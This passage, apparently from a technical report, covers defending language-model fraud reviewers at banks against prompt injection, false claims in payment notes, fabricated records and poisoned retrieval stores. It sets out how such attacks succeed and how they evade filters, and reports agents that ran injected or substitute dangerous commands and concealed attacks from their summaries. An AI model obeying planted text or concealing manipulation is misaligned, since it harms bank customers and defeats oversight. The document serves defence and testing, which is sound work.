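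Someone also has to write the rules on what each kind of data may do. Choi and colleagues consider this hard for general assistants, which handle many kinds of data and can take many actions. A fraud reviewer handles perhaps a dozen fields and chooses among three or four verdicts. Its rules should therefore be easier to write, and the loss of useful work should be much smaller than in the table, though nobody appears to have measured this.

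### What signatures and name checks prove

Cryptography can show that a message is authentic, but not that its contents are true. A digital signature is a value that the sender computes from a message with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. A message authentication code also lets the receiver detect changes, but both sides share one secret key, so the receiver can't prove to an outsider which side wrote the message.

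These methods protect against someone who alters a payment in transit or inserts a false entry into the retrieval store, but not against a dishonest sender. If the sender typed a fabricated record into the reference text, the signature covers that record too, and it will pass the check. A signature also does not show who used the key. Algithami (2026) notes in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* that whoever holds a private key on a public blockchain directly controls the assets, so a thief's signature is as valid as the owner's.

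A valid signature can lend credibility to a lie. When Louck and colleagues attached one to the dishonest package, the attack succeeded in 69 of 72 tests, compared with all 72 without a signature. In half of the tests, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the description. Code should therefore verify signatures without presenting the result to the model as a sign of honesty.

A signature also verifies when a scammer has tricked the account's owner into paying. ABBL, Luxembourg's banking association, calls these payments technically valid but fraudulently induced. According to the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud*, they were the main reason customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit-transfer fraud in 2024.

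Payee-name checks address part of this problem. Under earlier EU rules, a bank executed a transfer correctly if it followed the account number, and it did not have to check the name. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) introduced Verification of Payee, which became compulsory in the euro area on 9 October 2025 and will extend to the other member states by 9 July 2027. The sender's bank passes the name and account number to the payee's bank, which compares them with its records. The sender then learns whether they match and, if they nearly match, sees the name on the account.

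Verification of Payee gives the sender a warning, but the sender may pay anyway. If the check was done properly, the bank isn't liable for money that goes to the wrong person because of a wrong account number. The check can expose an invoice that combines a real supplier's name with a criminal's account number, but not a fraudster who uses an account in his own name or has registered a company with a suitable name. It doesn't examine the reference text.

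A failed match doesn't prove fraud either. The Euro Banking Association's *A match made in heaven?* (2025) warned before the launch that each bank could apply its own matching rules, so "ABC Ltd" might fail to match "ABC Limited". Trading names cause similar mismatches. The check accepts names of up to 140 characters but the transfer allows only 70, so software may cut a long name short. The association, an industry body, feared that customers who saw too many warnings about harmless mismatches would learn to ignore the warnings. A year after the launch, *Ein Jahr Empfängerüberprüfung beim Banking* (2026), in the German trade publication IT Finanzmagazin, was still asking whether the check had brought more burden than protection.

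Britain has a similar service, Confirmation of Payee. The Scottish Government's *scotpayments confirmation of payee driving efficiency and fraud prevention* (2025) reports that 12% of its "no match" results were for accounts that did not exist, and estimates that about 5% of all checks should prompt a fraud investigation. A bank that received alerts on one payment in 20 would have far too many to treat each as fraud.

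For a fraud-review model, the useful output of a payee name check is the result code: match, close match, no match or check not possible. The bank should record the code as a trusted field but leave out the returned name, since the payee chose that text. A "no match" can add to other evidence of risk, but that evidence still counts if the result is a "match".

### Keeping or dropping the reference text

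The obvious objection to this separation is that it loses evidence. For example, a victim may type the name of a fake investment scheme or a phrase the bank has seen in earlier frauds.

Louck and colleagues measured the equivalent loss for software packages. Deleting all free text stopped every attack, but it also changed 12.7% of the choices one model made when there was no attack, and 21.0% of another's. They read seven of the changed choices in a smaller sample and judged six worse. No comparable figure exists for payments. A package description explains what the product does, whereas "March rent" adds little to a monthly transfer, so deleting the text would probably do less harm to a bank's decisions on routine payments. It could do more harm in scam cases.

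One compromise is to use ordinary code to extract a few fixed features, such as whether the text contains a web address or telephone number, whether it resembles text from confirmed frauds, and whether an invoice number appears on earlier payments. The sender can influence a feature's value but can't pass a sentence to the model. In Louck and colleagues' tests, simple pattern matching caught all 204 reworded claims that had got past a language-model checker, with one false alarm in 177 ordinary descriptions. But these patterns match the form of the text, so they will miss a scam worded in a new way.

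Features can also let honest text help a customer safely. If the text mentions an invoice, code can search the ledger for earlier payments under the same contract and pass the results to the model. The evidence in the payment's favour then comes from the ledger entries, and the sender's text is used only to find them.

One especially useful check is whether a sender has the authority to make a claim, which Louck and colleagues call "standing". A publisher may describe its own package but has no standing to announce that a competitor's is finished. Software can apply this rule without knowing whether the announcement is true. Their check flagged 0.9% of 645 pairs of genuine descriptions. Deleting the flagged sentences stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had succeeded without the check, and changed none of 348 ordinary choices.

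The same rule would work well for payments. A sender can explain what the money is for, but isn't a valid source on whether the bank's fraud team approved the transfer. Few honest customers would have a reason to claim such approval, so a bank could treat the claim as a warning sign. The rule would still miss lies about the sender's own affairs, such as a false claim to be paying a cousin.

Somebody or something has to interpret the text to apply the rule, and a language model in that job can also fail. An early version of Louck and colleagues' sentence finder began carrying out the task written in the data it was supposed to examine. The bank can limit the damage by reading the text in a separate step whose output may raise suspicion but never lower it:

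$$r = \max(r_0, r_t)$$

Here $r_0$ is the risk score from trusted fields alone, $r_t$ is the score from the separate reading of the text, and $r$ is the final score. Since $r$ can't be smaller than $r_0$, no instruction, false claim or fabricated record in the text can make a payment look safer than the trusted fields do. This holds only if the system calculates $r_0$ without any exposure to the text, including the notes on retrieved payments.

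Using both scores causes more false alarms. If the two scores wrongly flag shares $a$ and $b$ of legitimate payments, and their errors are independent, together they wrongly flag a share of $a + (1 - a)b$. The detector imagined at the start caught 138 of 154 frauds among a million card payments and raised about 1,000 false alarms. If the text step also wrongly flags one legitimate payment in a thousand and catches half of the 16 missed frauds, the bank would stop eight more frauds but raise about 1,000 more false alarms, or 125 for each extra fraud stopped. For credit transfers, where the same detector missed only two frauds in a million, the text step would raise about 1,000 more false alarms to stop one more fraud. The text step would therefore have to be far more precise than the main detector, or run only on payments that already look somewhat suspicious.

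Honest customers also lose the chance to explain themselves, which Monzo's system gives them. Under a strict one-way rule, a good explanation could reduce the estimated risk only after code or an analyst had confirmed it.

The rule also gives attackers a new way to harm innocent people. If text can raise the recipient's risk score, an attacker can send someone a few cents with a note about drugs or stolen cards, and the bank may freeze the recipient's account. Thousands of such payments could overwhelm analysts with alerts. The bank can prevent much of this harm by letting text raise suspicion only about the payment and the sending account. It can also require evidence from a trusted field before it blocks anything, so that text alone leads at most to a review.

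## Monitoring for manipulation while the system runs

Banks rely on code to keep customers' text from affecting a verdict, and one mislabelled field can let the text through. Some banks will also let a customer's explanation lower the assessed risk, as Monzo does. In both cases, the bank needs to detect when text has wrongly changed a verdict.

### Filters that check the text first

A prompt-injection classifier is usually a small language model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and software blocks the text if the score is above a threshold. The check takes little compute, but the classifier scores the text alone and cannot compare it with a ledger.

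*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested how well such filters find commands planted in cloud-computing logs and error reports. Of 32 records with planted commands, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and an open-source classifier from ProtectAI each caught one, and Google's Model Armor caught none. Amazon's filter did not inspect the results of an agent's tool calls, where the logs arrived. Yet the filters caught the same commands when Shah presented them without the surrounding log. Shah attributes the misses to timestamps, service names and error messages, which make a command look like ordinary operational text, while developers train classifiers mostly on blunt orders.

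A bank could filter each payment note separately before software adds it to a case file. That should help with crude commands, but bunq's filters missed a description that looked normal on its own.

Sending borderline scores to an analyst will not catch many of the missed attacks either. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set the thresholds of three published detectors so that each wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless texts in a standard collection. At those thresholds, they missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. On average, they gave the missed texts a probability of 1% or less of being attacks, far below the threshold. One detector's calibration error, the average gap between its stated probabilities and the true frequencies, was 0.91 over the attacks alone but only 0.06 over all texts, because harmless texts far outnumbered attacks.

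False alarms are just as easy to underestimate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found that a detector with an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data still flagged about a third of harmless texts on security-related topics. For the three detectors they trained, no threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of those texts. They chose the texts to be difficult, and an ordinary payment note such as "March rent" would be flagged far less often. But according to *PromptShield* (2025), even the roughly 3% of harmless use that PromptGuard, a popular detector, wrongly flagged at its standard setting is too much for most practical systems. At that setting, PromptGuard caught 22.8% of attacks.

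When manipulative text is rare, a filter for it can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten payments in ten million contain such text, and a filter catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The filter would catch nine and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so roughly one alert in 11,000 would be real. At five minutes per alert, analysts would need more than 8,000 hours to review them all. To raise no more false alarms than real ones, the filter could wrongly flag only about one payment in a million.

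The bank can greatly reduce false alarms by running the filter only on payments that the language model will review, since injected text can't affect the model unless the model reads it. If the model reviews 10,000 of the ten million payments, including all ten manipulated ones, the same filter raises about 100 false alarms, and one alert in 12 is real.

### Models that clean the text

A cleaning model deletes suspicious passages and lets the rest through. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, built one from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They took about 19,000 examples of a task with accompanying text, planted instructions from other examples in the texts, and trained the model to return the texts without them. They varied the position of the planted instructions and included some untouched texts so that the model learned to leave harmless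 material alone.

DataFilter receives the operator's task as well as the text, because some instructions belong in the text. For example, a user who asks for a summary of a to-do list wants the items kept. An early version that did not receive the task stopped every attack in one set of tests, but only by deleting everything that looked like an instruction.

In simulated office, travel and banking tasks with GPT-4o, the two strongest standard attacks succeeded about 42% of the time without a defence and at most 0.2% of the time with DataFilter. DataFilter reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 81.4% to 79.4%, while two detectors, a newer PromptGuard and DataSentinel, reduced it to 71.1% and 36.6%. DataFilter added less than 0.6 seconds and $0.0005 per task. An attacker who knew about the defence and used another language model to keep improving the planted text succeeded 83% of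 the time against DataFilter, and even more often against the other defences tested.

Like other defences against injected commands, DataFilter would probably leave false claims in place. Deleting commands can also destroy evidence of manipulation, because payment notes don't normally contain instructions to an AI system. A bank that cleans its text should keep the original and show analysts what the cleaning model removed.

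### Scoring the case with and without the text

A false claim may give a filter nothing to find, but if it works, it changes the score. The bank can measure the change by running the case twice:

$$d = s_{\text{without}} - s_{\text{with}}$$

Here $s$ is the risk score, computed once without the customer's text and once with it. A positive $d$ means that the text made the payment look safer. The run without the text must also leave out the notes on any retrieved payments.

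The scores in this table are invented, and the bank sends any payment with a risk of 0.50 or more to an analyst.

| Payment | Risk without text | Risk with text | $d$ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly transfer marked "March rent" | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 | Ordinary |
| Large transfer to a new payee, with a note claiming that the bank approved it | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.65 | Suspicious, as the claim alone clears the payment |
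| Large transfer to a new payee, described as a house deposit | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Possibly honest, but needs confirmation |
| Transfer naming a known investment scam | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.40 | An ordinary fraud alert |
| Transfer resembling several planted payments | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.00 | Missed |

A difference in score is most suspicious when it is a large drop in risk that puts the payment below the threshold and depends on a claim the ledger doesn't support. A large drop alone isn't enough to show manipulation, because honest text also changes the score, which is why the bank gives it to the model. The bank therefore has to compare each difference with those it finds on honest payments of the same kind.

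Some of the difference will also be due to chance, as in Zhang and Stadie's repeated forecasts. Running each version several times and comparing the averages would reduce this noise, but every run requires another model call, so the check is best reserved for cases the model is about to clear.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use a similar comparison to protect AI agents. When an agent proposes a risky action, such as sending a message, their software removes one piece of outside text at a time and calculates

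$$\Delta_X(Y) = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X).$$

$C$ is the full input, $X$ is the piece removed, and $P$ is the probability that the model takes action $Y$. If a passage raises that probability from 0.3 to 0.9, its influence is the logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The software calculates the influence of the user's request in the same way. The basic test treats a passage as suspect if it influences the action more than the request does. Kim and colleagues report that attacks almost never succeeded against this defence in two sets of simulated tasks.

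A fraud review has nothing like a user's request to compare the verdict against, because the verdict is supposed to depend on the evidence. *AttriGuard* (2026), the defence that stopped few attacks in Louck and colleagues' tests, also covers only an agent's actions. It explicitly excludes attacks that change what a model writes, which would include attacks that change a fraud verdict.

Removing text does nothing against planted records that mislead through their amounts and labels. The bank could also remove retrieved records and check whether the verdict changes, but removing them one at a time may not be enough. Suppose the model follows the majority label and the system retrieves 20 records, of which ten are planted payments from one account labelled legitimate, seven are frauds and three are honest payments. If the bank removes one planted payment, most of the remaining 19 records are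 still labelled legitimate and the verdict stays the same. If it removes all ten, seven of the remaining ten are frauds and the verdict changes. The bank should therefore remove all the records from one customer together, and do the same for accounts it believes one person controls.

### Counterfactual checks in anti-money-laundering triage

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, make the removal of evidence part of a larger system. Banks' anti-money-laundering (AML) software raises alerts about suspicious activity, and analysts decide whether to dismiss each one, keep monitoring the customer or escalate the case. The system recommends one of these outcomes in three stages:

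1. **Evidence retrieval.** Software collects a small bundle of evidence on the alert, including bank policies, the customer's profile, the rule that raised the alert, relevant transactions and similar past cases. It reserves space for each type of evidence and gives every item an identifier.
2. **Required citations.** The language model must cite at least one item in every paragraph of its explanation and list contradictory or missing evidence separately. Code checks that the cited items exist and that amounts and dates match them. If a check fails, the model has to revise its answer.
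3. **Counterfactual checks.** Software makes a small, plausible change to the case, such as removing a transaction that the model called important, and runs the model again. If the model really relied on that transaction, its recommendation or explanation should change accordingly.

Torres and colleagues tested the system mainly on a public dataset of 20,000 synthetic alerts and more than 16 million transactions, modelled on confidential records from the bank Spar Nord. They used the oldest 70% of alerts for training and the newest 20% for testing.

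| Method | PR-AUC | Precision | Recall | Citation validity | Counterfactual faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.78 | – | – |
| Tabular model | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.66 | – | – |
| Model of the transaction network | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.71 | – | – |
| Language model alone | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Language model with retrieval and citations | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
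| Full system | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.76 |

PR-AUC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold for escalation changes. A perfect ranking of the alerts scores 1, and a random ranking scores roughly the share of alerts that are truly suspicious. The full system had the best score, 0.75, and unlike FinFRE-RAG, it beat the tabular model. But its precision was 0.53, so almost half of the alerts it escalated were harmless.

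Citation validity of 0.98 means that 98% of the cited identifiers were in the evidence bundle, but it does not measure whether the claims were correct. On a stricter measure, the names and figures in 88% of the explanations' sentences appeared in the cited evidence. To measure counterfactual faithfulness, the researchers removed an important cited item and ran the model again. The score of 0.76 means that the model stopped citing the item and adjusted its answer as expected about three quarters of the time.

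Torres and colleagues did not test the system against an attacker. Their "adversarial evidence test" used only mildly conflicting or incomplete information, and they give no separate result for it. They also don't name the language models they used, which makes their figures hard to compare with other work.

High scores on these measures would not protect a bank from false claims by customers. Suppose the model cites a false claim in a customer's note. The citation is valid, the note supports the model's sentence, and removing the note changes the verdict, so the model's explanation is also faithful. The removal test is more useful for finding the item that decided the case. Code can then look up who wrote that item and reject the verdict if it was the customer.

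The repeated model calls are expensive, so Torres and colleagues suggest running the full process only on high-risk or ambiguous alerts. A bank that is also looking for manipulation should choose those alerts with a score that doesn't depend on customers' text. Otherwise, a false statement that lowered the risk score would also keep that case from being checked.

### What the explanation leaves out

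A monitor must look for omissions as well as explicit labels such as "benign", as the corrupted summaries in Pandey and Bhujang's tests showed. Code can check for omissions if it first uses the trusted fields to work out what the report should mention. It might find that the payee is new, the amount is ten times the customer's usual payment, and someone logged in from an unfamiliar device that morning. The model then has to address each fact in a separate field of the report, and the code sends the case to an analyst if any field is empty. This check won't catch a report that mentions every fact but gives an innocent explanation for each.

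A model may also fail to mention that the customer's text contradicts other evidence. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, questions they normally answered correctly, each with a document that supported a wrong answer. Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. Models were much more likely to keep the right answer when they mentioned it, though Gemini and Qwen models sometimes mentioned it and still gave the wrong one. Gemini and the two open models mentioned the conflict more often in their written reasoning than in their answers, so a bank with access to the reasoning should monitor that too.

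Asking the model about contradictions in a separate question may help. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), models received instructions to adopt two incompatible personas. They mentioned the conflict in some form in 96% of responses when asked directly whether the personas were compatible, but in only half of their answers to ordinary tasks. The experiment covered conflicting instructions, not conflicting evidence, but a bank could easily test the same approach by asking the model whether anything in the customer's text contradicts the records.

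A model may mention a conflict in the evidence but make a recommendation that doesn't reflect it. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this in scripted conversations about health, finance, technical safety and the environment. At each of four turns, the system retrieved five documents, some of them misleading, and added them to those from earlier turns. The model had to reconcile the evidence in the third turn and make a recommendation in the fourth.

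Acknowledging the contradiction made almost no difference to how often the four main models, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, made dangerous recommendations. Human reviewers found that the rate differed by at most about two percentage points between conversations with and without an acknowledgement. In a small sample from larger Qwen models, most conversations with an acknowledgement still ended in dangerous advice. Telling the models that they could express uncertainty made them acknowledge conflicts far more often. It also cut one Qwen model's rate of dangerous recommendations, as judged by people, from 15% to 8%, but it did not help every model.

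Yu and colleagues call their study a qualitative diagnosis because the automated judges behind most of their figures greatly overstated the danger. They also tested small, old models. Luo and colleagues' results are more encouraging about recent models, but those models already had the right answers, whereas a model reviewing payments for fraud has no information about a stranger's payment until it receives the records.

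The agents in Shah's experiment showed a similar gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the planted command in 72% of trials and never ran it exactly as written, but in 19% of trials it ran a different dangerous command. A bank should not count a model's expression of doubt as a successful defence. If a report mentions a contradiction but still recommends closing the case, software should override the recommendation and send the case to an analyst.

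### Evidence from outside the model

The bank can also look for manipulation using signals that the language model's output does not affect. The table lists four of them. Their usefulness against manipulated payment reviews has mostly been inferred rather than measured.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with a tabular model that never receives the text | Payments that the language model clears despite suspicious amounts, timing or accounts | Frauds that look ordinary in those fields, and wrong labels that mislead both models | Many harmless disagreements |
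| Clusters of small payments with unusual reference text | Attempts to plant text before a later fraud | A single payment, or ordinary notes sent slowly | False alarms about shared bills, jokes and account checks |
| Random human review of cleared cases | Errors of any kind, including new attacks | Most rare attacks, unless the sample is large | Analysts' time |
| Later fraud reports | Frauds that got past the system | Frauds nobody reports, and payments between an attacker's own accounts | Days or weeks of delay |

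If the language model's job is to close the tabular model's false alarms, every case it closes is a disagreement between the two models, and sending all of these to analysts would defeat its purpose. A better alert triggers when the tabular model rates a payment as high risk and the language model clears that payment only if the customer's text is included in its input.

Part of the case for looking at clusters comes from research on AI agents. In *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) generated 12,000 synthetic conversations in which attacks developed over several steps. Their detector used 42 features of the conversation so far, many borrowed from payment-fraud detection, such as sudden bursts of risky activity and unfamiliar recipients. It stopped 92% of attacks, compared with 15% for a classifier that judged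 each step alone, and took less than five milliseconds. The multi-step design of the attacks favoured their method, but the result still shows why a filter that checks one payment note at a time can miss an attack spread across several.

A bank could count small incoming payments from new senders, compare their notes for similar wording, and check whether the same wording reaches many accounts. A single two-cent transfer, like the one in the test at bunq, would not create a pattern these checks could detect. Repeated attempts might, especially if the attacker were trying out different notes.

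Random review finds rare attacks slowly. Suppose the model clears 10,000 cases, ten of them because of manipulation. Analysts who review 100 at random have about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If re-scoring places all ten among the 500 cases with the largest falls in risk, reviewing 100 of those 500 at random raises the chance to about 90%. The bank should still choose some cases at random from all those the model cleared, because re-scoring misses planted records. Reviewers should examine the original records before they read the model's explanation, or they may repeat its mistake.

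Among these signals, only later fraud reports can show how many reported frauds the model cleared. The bank should link every report to the model's original verdict and check whether the customer's text or a retrieved record had lowered the risk the model assigned. Several reported frauds with similar notes would be much stronger evidence of manipulation than a single one.

### After an alert

An alert should first stop the model's verdict from taking effect. The bank holds the payment if the money has not moved; otherwise, it can contact the receiving bank and try to recover the money. The bank should tell the customer about any delay, but not which words caused the alert. The account's owner may be the victim of a scam, so staff should contact them using details the bank already holds, not a telephone number in the payment note.

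The bank then scores the case again without any customer-written text. If the risk score rises sharply, an analyst takes over. If it stays low, the alert may be false, but the retrieved records could still be misleading. The bank can test for this by scoring the case once more without the records from closely linked accounts. Checking the case against the ledger will reveal any transaction that exists only in the text.

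Before anyone cleans or corrects the file, the bank should save exactly what the model received, including the original text, the system prompt, and the retrieved records in the order they appeared. It should also save the model's version, its output and any available reasoning. The retrieval store changes as new payments arrive, so investigators may be unable to reconstruct the input a week later. The saved text could mislead a model again if an analyst pastes it into another AI assistant or the case file enters the retrieval store, so the bank should keep it out of both.

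Finally, investigators search for related cases, using ordinary text search to find the same or similar wording in other payments and account records to connect senders, recipients and devices. The retrieval logs are just as important, because one planted record may have influenced many verdicts. During the investigation, the bank should exclude the suspect record from retrieval but leave it in the ledger. It should then reopen every case that the model cleared with that record in its input.

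## Testing a fraud detector before and after deployment

Gabani surveyed 18 sources on fraud and investigation and found no published test of a complete fraud-review system against several kinds of manipulation. Existing experiments mostly test one kind at a time, usually outside payments, so a bank has to test its own system to learn how it would behave.

Gabani began with the reference lists of three earlier surveys and added papers by searching and following citations in April and May 2026. For each source, Gabani recorded what the language model did and what evidence supported using it that way. Gabani found five newer papers in July and mentions them, but the counts stop in May. Gabani worked alone, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have classified the sources differently. Banks may also test fraud detectors privately, and have good reason to keep the results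 from fraudsters.

Gabani proposes a test that combines planted instructions with a poisoned retrieval store, lets the attacker adapt over several rounds, and measures how well the system recovers after the bank responds. A bank should add false claims and fabricated records to the test.

### Six versions of every case

Testers can prepare several versions of each past case with a known outcome, changing one thing at a time. Any consistent difference between the verdicts then comes from the change, not from differences between customers. The last column of the table gives invented results for 120 frauds that the detector flagged when it first received them.

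| Version | What the testers change | Frauds cleared, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, run again | Nothing | 2 |
| Harmless text | Add an ordinary payment note | 5 |
| False claim | Add a note of similar length with an untrue statement about the payment | 23 |
| Instruction | Add a note that gives the model a command | 0 |
| Fabricated record | Add a note laid out like another transaction | 8 |
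| Planted neighbour | Add similar past payments, labelled legitimate, to a copy of the retrieval store | 14 |

Testers need the harmless-text version because any added text can change a verdict. An ordinary invoice number may make a payment look more businesslike, and a longer input may draw the model's attention away from the amount. Some verdicts also change by chance. Without this version, a tester would report that the fabricated record succeeded 8 times in 120, or 6.7% of the time. But the detector also cleared five of the same frauds when the added text was harmless, so most of those eight successes may not be due to the forgery.

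Because the cases are matched, a calculation can show whether the difference is more than chance. Suppose two frauds cleared with both the harmless note and the fabricated record, six cleared only with the fabricated record, and three only with the harmless note. If the fabricated record had no effect of its own, each of those last nine frauds would be equally likely to clear only with the record or only with the note. Six or more would then clear only with the record about 25% of the time, so this result is weak evidence of an effect. For the false claim, suppose 20 frauds cleared only with the claim and two only with the harmless note. If the claim had no effect, 20 or more of those 22 would clear only with the claim less than once in 10,000 tests.

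Testing a planted neighbour requires a different control, because the testers change the store and leave the payment's text alone. They can add the same number of unrelated payments to another copy of the store and compare the verdicts. They should also record whether the search retrieved the planted payments, since otherwise they can't tell whether the model resisted the attack or never saw it. Before language models were used to review payments, researchers in 2021 and 2022 added or altered transactions to fool payment classifiers. Those classifiers did not read notes, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

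### What to count

The main measure is the share of frauds that an altered version newly clears:

$$\text{newly cleared} = \frac{\text{frauds flagged in the original but cleared in the altered version}}{\text{frauds flagged in the original}}$$

Leaving out frauds that the detector missed before any text was injected keeps its ordinary mistakes from being counted as successful attacks. It also introduces a small bias, because the detector flagged some of the remaining frauds only by chance and will miss them on a second run even without injected text. Rerunning the original transactions measures this bias.

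The testers should make the same changes to legitimate cases and measure the change in false alarms, because a detector that flagged every payment as fraud would never clear a manipulated one. A new defence can push a model toward flagging everything, as InjectDefuser did with Gemma. Some of the legitimate cases should contain true statements that resemble the attacks, such as a reference to an invoice the bank can find in its ledger. Otherwise the bank cannot tell whether the detector checks such claims or treats them all as suspicious.

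Before testing a system that writes reports, the testers should list the facts that each report must mention, then count how many are missing from the results. They should also count refusals and answers that the next program cannot read. If the system lets a fraudulent payment through after either, they should count it among the newly cleared frauds.

### What zero successes can show

In the invented results, the instruction never worked, just as override commands never changed a classification in Pandey and Bhujang's tests. Zero out of 120 sounds reassuring, but the true rate could still be well above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all 120 fail is $(1-p)^{120}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

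$$(1-p)^{120} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/120} \approx 2.5\%$$

If no injection attempt succeeds during testing, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the success rate, with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, a bank would need about 3,000 trials without a success.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, where the rate matters even more because nearly all payments are legitimate. A detector that wrongly flagged none of 120 legitimate payments in a test could still be flagging 2.5% of legitimate payments overall, 25 times the one-in-a-thousand rate assumed for the card detector at the start. Banks have plenty of legitimate payments to test with.

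These limits assume that the trials are independent. A tester who rewords one message 120 times and attaches every version to the same payment learns mostly about that one case. Spreading the trials over many cases and several independently written messages gives better evidence. The limits also apply only to attacks like those in the test, and a fraudster may use a different kind.

### How success rates grow with repeated attempts

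*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with government AI institutes and several leading developers. In it, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The models were acting as agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. To succeed, an attack had to make the model carry out a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep the model's final answer from revealing the attack. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make an assistant mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of the summary, which is similar to making a fraud reviewer close an alert quietly.

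Every model failed at least some of the time. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
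| 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 2.5% | 22% | 92% |
| 8.5% | 59% | more than 99% |

The middle row uses the limit from the 120-trial test. A bank that saw no successes in 120 trials therefore cannot rule out that an attacker with 100 attempts would almost always succeed at least once.

The formula often overstates the danger, however, because some targets are much harder than others. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5. If they had spread these evenly over the 37 scenarios in the results, each scenario would have received about 324, and the formula predicts at least one success in 80% of them. Participants succeeded in only 13 scenarios, or 35%. More of the same attempts would probably have achieved little in the others. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic tested a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, as it operated a computer screen without extra safeguards. Attacks succeeded 17.8%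 of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200, whereas the formula predicts 78.6% after about eight attempts.

The formula can also understate the danger because attackers learn. Several models in the competition began to fail more often after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants were reusing a strategy that had worked. One participant's template, with only small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios, against nine models. A bank could see the same pattern. If one false explanation gets a fraudulent payment cleared, later payments with the same explanation are not independent attempts, and many of them may clear too.

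### What counts as an attempt

An attack's success rate depends heavily on which attempts are counted. Dziemian and colleagues report an overall rate of 3.2%, counting every attempt, including practice runs that participants never submitted for judging. Dividing the same successes by the 67,634 submissions would give 12.8%. The lower figure better describes an attacker who has to try everything on the real target, while the higher one is closer for a fraudster who can practise on a copy of the detector and send only the most promising text.

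The competition also favoured attackers because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, whereas a fraudster rarely sees any of the bank's prompt. Participants chose their own targets, so effort was uneven, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. The paper's authors include staff from some of the companies whose models were tested, but the organisers hid the models' names from participants.

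Successful attacks did not always work a second time, even against the same model. Bank testers should therefore run each version several times and report how often the verdict changed. An attack that clears a payment in only one run out of five is still useful to a fraudster, who can try it from five accounts.

These results come from models released in 2025. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026 and followed it with a three-week contest against agents in commercial use. No comparable contest for payment-fraud reviewers has appeared.

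### Tests on financial agents

The closest large test in finance is *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of 31 simulated workplaces for AI agents. The agents handled tasks such as approving loans and reviewing international transfers, and could change the workplace's databases. *FinVault* defines 107 weaknesses based on real regulatory violations, such as approving a loan above the limit or sending money despite a match on a sanctions list. Each weakness was tested with eight attacks using different techniques, plus one legitimate request. Software checked what the agent did, so an agent that objected to a request and then carried it out still failed.

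Across ten models, the average success rate ranged from 6.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50.0% for Qwen3-Max. The share of weaknesses that at least one of the eight attacks exploited was much higher:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Weaknesses exploited at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |

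Which Claude model was safer depends on the measure. Haiku resisted slightly more attacks, but Sonnet had fewer weaknesses that any attack could exploit. The second measure matters more to a bank that expects attackers to persist, and the first to a bank that can freeze an account after one failed attempt. If eight attempts on Haiku had each had an independent 6.7% chance of success, they would have exposed 43% of its weaknesses. The actual share was lower, so here too some targets were far harder than others.

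Yang and colleagues also tested three guard models, separate models that screen requests for danger. Llama Guard 4 detected 61.1% of the attacks but flagged 29.9% of the legitimate requests, so a test without legitimate requests would have made it look quite effective. Llama Guard 3 did worse than guessing, since it flagged a larger share of the legitimate requests (43.9%) than of the attacks (37.4%). GPT-OSS-Safeguard had the fewest false alarms, at 12.2%, but caught only 22.1% of the attacks. At these rates, none of the three would be usable for screening payments.

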